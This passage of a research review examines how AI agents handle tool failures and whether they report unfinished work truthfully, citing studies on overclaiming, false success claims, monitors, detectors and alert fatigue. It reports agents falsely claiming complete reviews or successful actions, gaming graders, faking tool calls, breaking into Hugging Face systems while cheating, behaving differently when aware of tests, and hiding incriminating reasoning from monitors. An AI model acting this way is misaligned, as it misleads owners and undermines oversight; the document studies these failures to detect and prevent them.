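If an agent stops at every explicit error, it gives no wrong answers after such errors and no right ones either. If it continues, it gives some of both. Let *c* be the share of runs that end in a correct answer and *f* the share that end in a confident wrong one. Continuing is then better if a wrong answer does less than *c*/*f* times as much harm as a right answer does good. The results from Kaynar and colleagues, averaged over their four models, give these limits:

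| Error | Correct | Confidently wrong | Admitted failure or gave no result | Limit, *c*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 0.4 |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 4.1 |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 5.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 9.1 |

After a denied permission, agents were more than twice as likely to end with a wrong answer as with a right one, so stopping was usually better. After a locked database, continuing was better unless a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as a right one did good. The model matters at least as much as the type of fault. Over all faults, including silent ones, this break-even ratio was 12 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. A fixed rule to stop or to continue would therefore be wrong for many combinations of agent and fault.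 Neither rule helps with a silent fault, because an agent that hasn't noticed anything continues by default.

Agents are also better at working around a broken tool than at stopping when there is no workaround. With permanent explicit errors and ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 percent of the tasks that had a simple substitute for the broken tool. When there was no substitute and the right response was to stop, it stopped in 6 percent of tasks, and no model did so in more than 9 percent. In one such task, a model kept calling later tools after an earlier step had permanently failed. This was partly because the ordinary instructions told the agent to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. With the longer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped correctly in 21 percent of these tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60 percent.

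### Asking for help and recovering

An agent that can't fix a fault can pass the problem to a person. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, studied this in 120 simulated healthcare scenarios, such as registering a patient in an emergency department. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote a plan after each of three rounds of trouble (light, medium and heavy). Each round added a technical fault, a difficulty with the patient and a problem such as a staff shortage, while earlier problems remained unsolved. The table gives the number of plans, out of 120, with each feature.

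| Feature of the plan | Light trouble | Heavy trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Tries another way to do the original task | 104 | 31 |
| Involves human support | 10 | 120 |
| Leaves the core of the task to a person | 0 | 88 |
| Makes a concrete request to an identifiable role or team | 5 | 62 |
| States a limit of the agent's own abilities | 8 | 34 |

At the medium level, 111 plans involved human support, but only 54 depended on a person to complete the core task. In the other 57, the agent asked for help and kept working, which is a sensible form of reduced service. At the heavy level, the agent sought help in every plan but told an identifiable role or team what to do in only 62. This is more worrying, because a general call for assistance may leave all staff thinking that somebody else will respond. In a good example of a specific request, from the medium level, the agent asked clinical staff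 to assess a patient's bleeding hand and told the technical team about a data fault.

Asking for help therefore recovers the work only if a particular person receives the request, accepts it and has what they need to finish. Counting every escalation as a success would wrongly give these agents full marks under heavy trouble. The change doesn't show a decline in the agents' abilities either, because the researchers removed other options as the trouble increased, and handing over may have been the best choice left. The agents also only wrote plans, with no tools to operate and no simulated nurse who might fail to turn up.

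### What a decisive test would measure

None of these experiments establishes how well the best current agents cope with tool failures. Kraishan's models were small or from older generations, and the gpt-oss models are much weaker than the best models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are stronger, but both date from spring 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 was tested only in the study without tools. The faults also differed from those a long-running agent can face. Kraishan's occurred once, early in a task limited to 15 tool calls, while an expired login can affect dozens of jobs over several days.

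A better test would run current frontier agents for days or weeks in a copy of a real working environment, with a calendar, a mailbox and scheduled jobs. It would combine explicit and silent faults with temporary and permanent ones. Some tasks would have another route to the goal, and in others the right response would be to stop. Fault-free runs of the same tasks would show how often agents raise false alarms and how much their results vary anyway. For each fault, the testers would record:

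- whether the agent noticed, judged by its actions as well as its messages;
- whether it identified the right cause;
- whether it chose a suitable response, including stopping;
- whether both the final state and the report to the user were correct;
- how much time and money it spent, and what damage it did.

The testers would score an honest partial answer above a confident wrong one. To address the dispute over self-diagnosis, they would compare the agent alone with the same agent plus an outside checker. To find out when continuing helps, they would randomly assign some runs to stop at the first detected fault and let the others continue. Detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 60 to 70 percent would take roughly 350 independent runs in each group. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so the testers would need hundreds of different tasks, many more than the 24 to 30 that Kraishan,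 Kaynar and Iannillo each used.

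## Whether agents report unfinished work truthfully

An agent that notices a problem helps its owner only if it reports it. Owners of long-running agents rarely watch each step, and many read only the final message. That message can be checked against the agent's tool log and the state of the files or accounts it worked on.

Researchers have measured both false success and overclaiming, which often occur together but can occur separately. An agent that fixes a bug but falsely says it ran the tests is overclaiming, even though the bug is gone. If a payment tool wrongly returns "OK" and the agent then says the refund went through, that is false success but not overclaiming, because nothing in the agent's record contradicts the message.

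### File reviews with unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured overclaiming with five file-review tasks, called OverclaimBench. The agents audited a billing service, reviewed a cloud configuration, decided whether payments software was ready for release, vetted 240 mathematical proofs, and turned a backlog of 519 documents into a plan for a software team. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. Each task's material fitted within the context window of every proprietary model tested, so length did not force those models to skip files.

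The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The report was misleading if it falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Leaving them out also went against the instructions, which asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

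Each of the twelve models attempted every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three software tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs, and 80.4 percent of the reports on those runs were misleading. The last three columns of the table break down the incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
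|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
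| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an outright false claim, but it usually didn't mention the work it had left unfinished. The more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones. The proprietary models each ran in their own company's software, which may account for some of the differences.

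Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other claims were accurate but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but it had never opened 85 of them. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so miscounting a few files can't be the main reason for the false claims.

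The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a service that stored full card numbers.

| What happened in the run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Agent falsely claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, partly because many of them were doing the proof review, where defects were hardest to spot. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had seen all of those lines and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. When an agent admits that its review is incomplete, the owner at least knows that more defects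 may remain. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 (58 percent) were missing from misleading reports.

These rates probably don't apply to shorter or simpler jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results for that model.

### Dividing the work among subagents

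An obvious remedy for skipped files is to have the agent divide the work among subagents, which each do a part and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 more runs with six Claude and GPT models. The instructions required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unopened files | 57.0% | 32.5% |
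| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents that delegated to subagents did better work and misled the owner less often overall. But when their review was incomplete, they were less likely to say so. They admitted a gap in only 12 of 195 incomplete runs, compared with 66 of 342 for agents without subagents. The higher rate of misleading reports in incomplete runs came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already misleading in more than nine out of ten such runs without subagents.

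One possible reason is that the coordinating agent depends on what its subagents tell it. If a subagent opens 30 of its 50 files and writes "review complete", the coordinator may repeat the claim. Smyth and colleagues point out that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may also have differed from those that subagents helped finish.

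### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents' tasks were to change flights, handle returns and fix phone problems, and a program compared the final state with the correct one. In one false success, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

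Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. They falsely reported success in 45 percent of the failures in the airline tasks and 48 percent of those in the retail tasks. Because most conversations in both areas succeeded, these false reports occurred in about one conversation in ten. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning often included an explanation of why the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

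In the telecom tasks, only 3 percent of failures were false successes. The simulated customer could check the result in these tasks, which may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in one area that differs from the others in many ways. An owner could easily try letting customers check results, for example by having the agent end each message with a link to the changed booking.

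Advani identified false successes by searching the final messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "has been processed". People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them. But the method can also count an agent that made the change it described and got another part of the task wrong, so some of these messages may have been accurate about the change they described.

Advani found a higher rate, 75.8 percent of failures, in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated shopping, payment and music apps. That figure is weak evidence about current agents because the runs used much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), and the analysis included only runs in which the agent recorded either success or failure at the end.

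### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and Microsoft sampled 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents during ordinary work on public software projects. They compared the claims in each report with the preceding record of the agent's work. In 162 reports (37.24 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

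This covers more than unfinished work, since a single wrong count or unsupported technical explanation was enough to qualify. In a separate analysis, the researchers examined 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3 percent of them. In most of the others, it had misread a count or a test result, given a faulty explanation, or credited real work to the wrong file or version.

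Many false claims accompanied real work, which makes them more convincing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version. A third added code to create missing database tables, but the code discarded every command because each began with a comment. The developer discovered the fix had failed after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

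Correcting a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times understate the delay because they leave out the gaps in which developers read, checked and typed. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9 percent in other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably annoyance at software that still didn't work.

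The harm done by false claims that nobody challenged is unknown. A developer might never rely on one, or might build on it for weeks.

### Why training might encourage false reports

The usual explanation for false reports is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads only the final message, a convincing false report scores as high as real work, and an honest message such as "I read 74 of the 240 proofs" may score lower. A false report also saves more effort on longer tasks.

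Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The grader may be unable to tell a false report from a true one, so the model learns that false reports are rewarded. Or the training tasks may be so short that the model always does what it reports. Training then never penalizes a false report, and the problem appears only when the model is given longer tasks. Better graders would address the first cause, but the second would also require training tasks tedious enough that the model might stop early.

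OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, which it says reduced the problem. But the GPT-5.6 models, released later, were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews. The training may not have carried over to long tasks that are possible but tedious. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing these models with a GPT-5.6 model that lacked such training.

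Other evidence shows that models exploit graders. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks, as the explanation predicts. It also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents expected the grader to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Yang and colleagues cite a milder case, in which a model trained to simulate tool results learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a model judge rose without any improvement in accuracy.

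None of this shows that training caused the false claims in the file reviews. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. The first copy's grader would be shown only the final message, and the second's would also be shown the tool log. If the explanation is right, the first copy should overclaim more.

### What the developers measure

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. So both companies treat such claims as an alignment problem as well as a quality problem.

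OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The total covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't mean that false completion claims also fell by half. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. An agent that falsely claims to have read a file usually has no such instructions, so this result measures a different weakness.

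Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If recognising a test makes a model more careful about its reports, the rates of false reports in system cards will be too low.

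Monitors also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal a false report. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Tool logs are better evidence, as long as the agent can't alter them.

### Comparing the report with the record

The simplest check is to compare the report with the tool log. In one of the release checks, Claude Opus 5 wrote: "I read all 221 modules / ~11.5k lines under /workspace/src—not a sample." The log showed that it had opened 175 modules and read about two-thirds of the lines. An honest message would have been:

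> I opened 175 of the 221 modules and read about 66 percent of the code. I've attached a list of the 46 modules I didn't open, including the one that defines the lines on customers' statements. I found three serious defects. There may be more in the unopened modules, so this review can't confirm that the software is ready for release.

The statement module, which the agent never opened, contained the fourth planted defect, a running balance that ignored whether each entry was a debit or a credit. An owner who reads the honest message still learns everything the agent achieved, and also learns where to look next.

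The harness could fill in the number of opened files itself, so the agent can't get it wrong. It should also keep the log where the agent can't edit it, given the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident. But a log of opened files doesn't show how carefully the agent read them. In 17.8 percent of the OverclaimBench runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half the lines. Some agents that did read a faulty proof restated the faulty step in corrected form, then certified that they had checked every line.

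Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state which version the claim applies to, the test conditions and anything still unchecked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the developer that it would start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. The researchers suggest that the agent instead report the test result and add, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

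Checking the final state is better for work that changes something. A query to the airline's database would have exposed the false refund, whatever the agent wrote. It wouldn't work for the file reviews, because reading a file doesn't change the final state. A check can also mislead if it tests the wrong thing, as with the healthy server that was still running the old version.

| Check | Good at catching | Main weakness |
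|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the tool log | Work the agent never did | Careless work, or work on the wrong item |
| Inspect the final state | Changes that never happened | Someone must specify the right result |
| Text classifier | Runs that resemble past false successes | Many false alarms; needs examples from each kind of work |
| Model judge | Claims that go beyond the evidence | Can trust confident wording; slower |

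Advani tested lightweight classifiers that learn from labelled examples which words or tool calls tend to accompany false success. One had an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks outside its training data, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it used only the sequence of tool calls. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge. When it flagged 10 percent of the customer-service runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong.

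Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13 percent of false successes when it flagged 10 percent of runs, the same rate as the classifier, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45 percent in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10 percent of the runs in its test could have caught no more than about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and on that measure the classifier still did clearly better, scoring 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

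Classifiers that detect false successes don't transfer well between domains. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7 at best. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83, but a personal agent might take months to produce that many false successes. Rewriting admissions of failure in confident language also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in about 20 to 25 percent of cases.

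### Weak judges and a strong detector

Published results on model judges seem to conflict, probably largely because the tests differed. Advani tried five judge models with several kinds of instructions, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations. Yang and colleagues built a judge called FaithDetector that scored 93.06 percent on its own test.

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
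|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Does the record support this claim? |
| Evidence | The conversation and tool results, or parts of them; for AppWorld, a list of calls | The full report and the work record before it |
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best score | AUROC of 0.64 | Macro-F1 of 93.06% |

Advani's question is harder to answer because a judge must work out what the right result would have been, whereas FaithDetector only has to compare each claim with the log. Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has moved her flight, and it has, but the airline's rules didn't allow the change. The task has failed, but comparing the message with the log wouldn't reveal this because every claim matches.

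Even when Advani gave judges the full task specification, the best AUROC was only 0.63, so missing information doesn't fully explain the weak results. Advani attributes them to the judges taking confident wording as evidence of success. The best result came from removing the agent's closing message, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success instead.

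The newer model matters too. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report, it scored 80.42 percent. FaithDetector's detailed guidance on what to check added another 12.6 points. Running GPT-6 Astra on Advani's conversations would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the question.

The scores aren't comparable either. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. The published results imply that about 480 of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful, so a detector that called every claim faithful would score about 44 percent. FaithDetector caught about 420 of the unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms, while asking the plain question caught about 290 and raised about 80. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share some of the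 detector's errors.

A judge's task is easier still when software has already established the facts. OverclaimBench gave its judge a list of the files that the agent hadn't opened, so the judge only had to decide whether the agent's report was consistent with that list. OverclaimBench repeated each judgement eight times, and all eight agreed for 91.1 percent of the incomplete runs. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but it suggests a sensible division of labour for a personal agent, in which ordinary software counts the files, emails or bookings and a model reads the report.

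Developers could also use such detectors in training, by scoring the agent's report separately from its work on the task. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might then learn to evade the detector, or to avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. They suggest testing the scoring on an overstated, an accurate and a needlessly vague report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the task, and only the accurate report should get full marks for honesty.

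## Whether failure signals reach a person who can act

Besides the agent's own report, the software around it produces error messages, log entries and alerts. Any of these can get lost before reaching someone who could fix the problem. Wu's study of a personal assistant provides the most detailed record of such losses. The assistant's unscheduled analysis job and its "Bad Gateway" message were two of the 22 incidents Wu investigated in full.

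### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The incidents occurred from 9 April to 2 June 2026. In each, part of the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator showed it working normally. Wu reports that the failures went unreported for between 13 hours and 60 days, and groups the incidents by how the signal was lost, because the same mechanisms recurred in unrelated jobs.

| Class | How the signal gets lost | Incidents | Example |
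|---|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | The code is right, but the operating system behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A command that Linux has and the Mac lacks made every tool look unavailable |
| Wrong assumptions | The code expects a file layout or format that the real system doesn't have | 4 | The register file that was in none of the expected places |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | A layer of software drops the error or strips out its cause | 5 | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
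| Fabrication | The system turns stray error text or other misplaced content into a plausible false message | 4 | An invented news story |
| Omitted steps and blind instruments | Someone forgets a manual step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty output looks normal | 8 | The job that nobody added to the timetable |

The 60-day silence belongs to the last class. Backups to an external disk kept failing with a permission error, and six successive explanations proved wrong. The Mac's security log finally showed that the operating system was denying scheduled programs access to the disk. It had also denied access to the diagnostic programs, which returned nothing, and the assistant's software recorded this as "normal/empty". The diagnostic programs now record a denied request separately from an empty result.

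A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70 percent of the failures, by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Unit tests found almost none of the 22 incidents, largely because Wu included only silent failures, which excludes any fault that a test caught straight away. The 70 percent may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output.

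Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped run the assistant, classified the incidents without an independent coder, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incidents come from one system with one owner, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so the longest silence may be well over 60 days. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems of several cooperating agents, gives some support from a different setting. About 75 percent of failures in those tests produced no error, only a plausible but unusable answer that someone had to read to recognise as a failure.

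### How an error page became a news story

One of the assistant's nightly jobs had a model extract findings from about 290 notes, then had it look for themes across them. One night it reported a crisis at Hugging Face. Wu traced the story back to a single malformed character:

1. Text copied from a website contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own. The program writing a request to the model crashed on it and left the request unfinished.
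2. The software that forwards requests to model providers rejected the fragment with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this message on the channel that also carried the job's results. The calling script saved everything on that channel in a cache, as if it were findings from the notes.
4. The model then looked for themes in the cache, found error messages about a platform, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
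5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

Except for the first crash, each component worked as its programmer intended. The most important repair was one operator that sends diagnostic messages to a separate error channel, so they can't end up in the results. An instruction telling the model not to invent facts was only a backup in case the other safeguards failed.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure, because the owner gets false evidence that the system is healthy instead of no evidence. In another case, the assistant stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions to change the Mac's disk permissions. Weeks later, it turned out that disk permissions had caused the backup failure, but the model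 had no grounds for its advice at the time.

The paper describes fabrication as specific to systems built on language models, but one of its four cases weakens that claim. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple script sent leftover headings in place of the review and recorded that a model had written them. Any fallback that fills in a template can produce such messages, though a language model makes them far more convincing.

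### What the checks prevented

Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the assistant's checks had worked. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of the incidents, and could have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Checks added after each incident would block at least half of the problem in 13 cases.

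The sample leaves out any incident that the checks prevented, which explains the zero as well as the unit tests' poor results. The 87 percent is the operators' judgement of their own repairs. Both figures are still consistent with most checks being written after something has gone wrong. It also matters how widely a repair applies. Two days after the operators fixed a missing line in one script, an automatic editing tool made the same mistake in eight others.

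For months, 67 of the checks tested nothing because their code was stored under a different field name from the one the program running them looked for. The program ran an empty command for each, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. The operators found out only when they broke something on purpose to test a new check and the check still passed.

### Warnings that stop on the way

An anecdote in Renze's *AI Agent Silent Failures*, told in the voice of an agent, shows how easily a warning can fail to reach anyone. Every two minutes, a health check looked for the program that handled the agent's conversations. On 21 March it found the program missing, and over six hours it logged a warning and exited 180 times. It notified nobody because its author had classed a missing program as a warning, and the check sent only failures to a person. Meanwhile, 47 messages got late replies, and one user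 restarted their own software, thinking the fault was there.

A system can also send a warning that never arrives. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted the company's main database by mistake, and colleagues then found that the store of daily backups was empty. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error each time. It sent failure emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a required authentication setting. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. GitLab restored the site from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours before the accident. The next most recent usable copy was almost 24 hours old.

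On 1 August 2012, a system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails about an error before the stock market opened. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them. The error came from old code on one of eight servers. Once the market opened, that server sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

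A warning may reach a language-model agent without reaching a person. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met several conditions. The catalogue sometimes ignored a condition and returned a number that was too high, without reporting an error. The harness could detect this with two extra queries, because the number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A.

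Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0 percent of faulty runs without a guard, and in 70.1 percent when the harness warned them that the count had failed a test. The warning lowered their stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but only 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned it, so most wrong answers gave the user no hint of a problem. When a second model judged the results, agents still reported the count in 77.4 percent of the runs it flagged.

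Telling the models that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18.2 percent, though the rate ranged from 0 to 59 percent across models. When the harness withheld the count, only 1.7 percent of answers were wrong. Three newer models from the GPT-5.6 family showed the same pattern, with 70.2 percent of answers wrong without a safeguard and 0.5 percent wrong when the harness withheld bad counts. The agents rarely found the right number another way, so the benefit is that users learn the answer is missing. For a long-running agent, the harness should send important warnings directly to the owner, since the agent can't be relied on to pass them along.

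### Flaws behind passing tests

Some failures produce no signal because the only check tests for something else. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks that required secure code. In 252 of 1,030 usable runs, the code passed its functional tests, but a security scanner or risk score flagged it as risky. The researchers reviewed these 252 runs by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

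In 82 cases the agent left out a protection, in 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

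Several frameworks included a reviewing agent, and it rarely flagged the problem. This finding is weaker than it sounds, since the 170 cases wouldn't include code that a reviewer had successfully corrected. The 170 cases in 1,030 runs also don't give a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues picked tasks partly to find more examples of particular flaws, looked only at code that the scanner or the score had flagged, and used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, throughout. But the cases show why an owner shouldn't treat "all tests passed" as a health signal for anything the tests don't cover. Better alert routing wouldn't have helped here, though a security scanner might have.

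### When most alerts are false

If the owner received every warning, most alerts about rare faults would be false, as with the monitors that predict failed runs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalizing this argument for systems that detect computer attacks, and says the problem remains a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

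The judge that Dip and colleagues tested flagged 82.4 percent of faulty runs and 13.9 percent of good ones. Suppose it monitored an agent that runs 1,200 jobs a month.

| Share of jobs with a fault | Correct alerts per month | False alerts per month | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 150 | 60% |
| 1% | 10 | 165 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 167 | 99% |

If 1 percent of jobs had a fault, the owner would get almost six alerts a day, but only about one every three days would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the judge could flag no more than about 0.8 percent of good jobs. Requiring a second, equally good judge to agree would cut the monthly alerts from 175 to about 31, of which 8 would be real. This assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently, which two language models reading the same log probably wouldn't.

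There is good evidence that people respond less when they get more alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million on-screen reminders to 112 primary care clinicians, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10 percent less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that volume and repetition reduce responses more than tiredness or simple habit does, although a comparison between clinicians can't prove it.

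People who supervise AI agents show something similar. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Researchers had replaced one of the commands with a dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic alternative, and a permission request differs from a failure notice. In normal use, people approved 97 percent of single commands but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

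Hospital staff also keep responding to the alarms that matter most. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, about 85 percent of them caused by technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed the most severe patient alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. When there were 60 more alarms an hour, staff took about half a second longer to confirm the severe ones and 12 seconds longer to confirm the others. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

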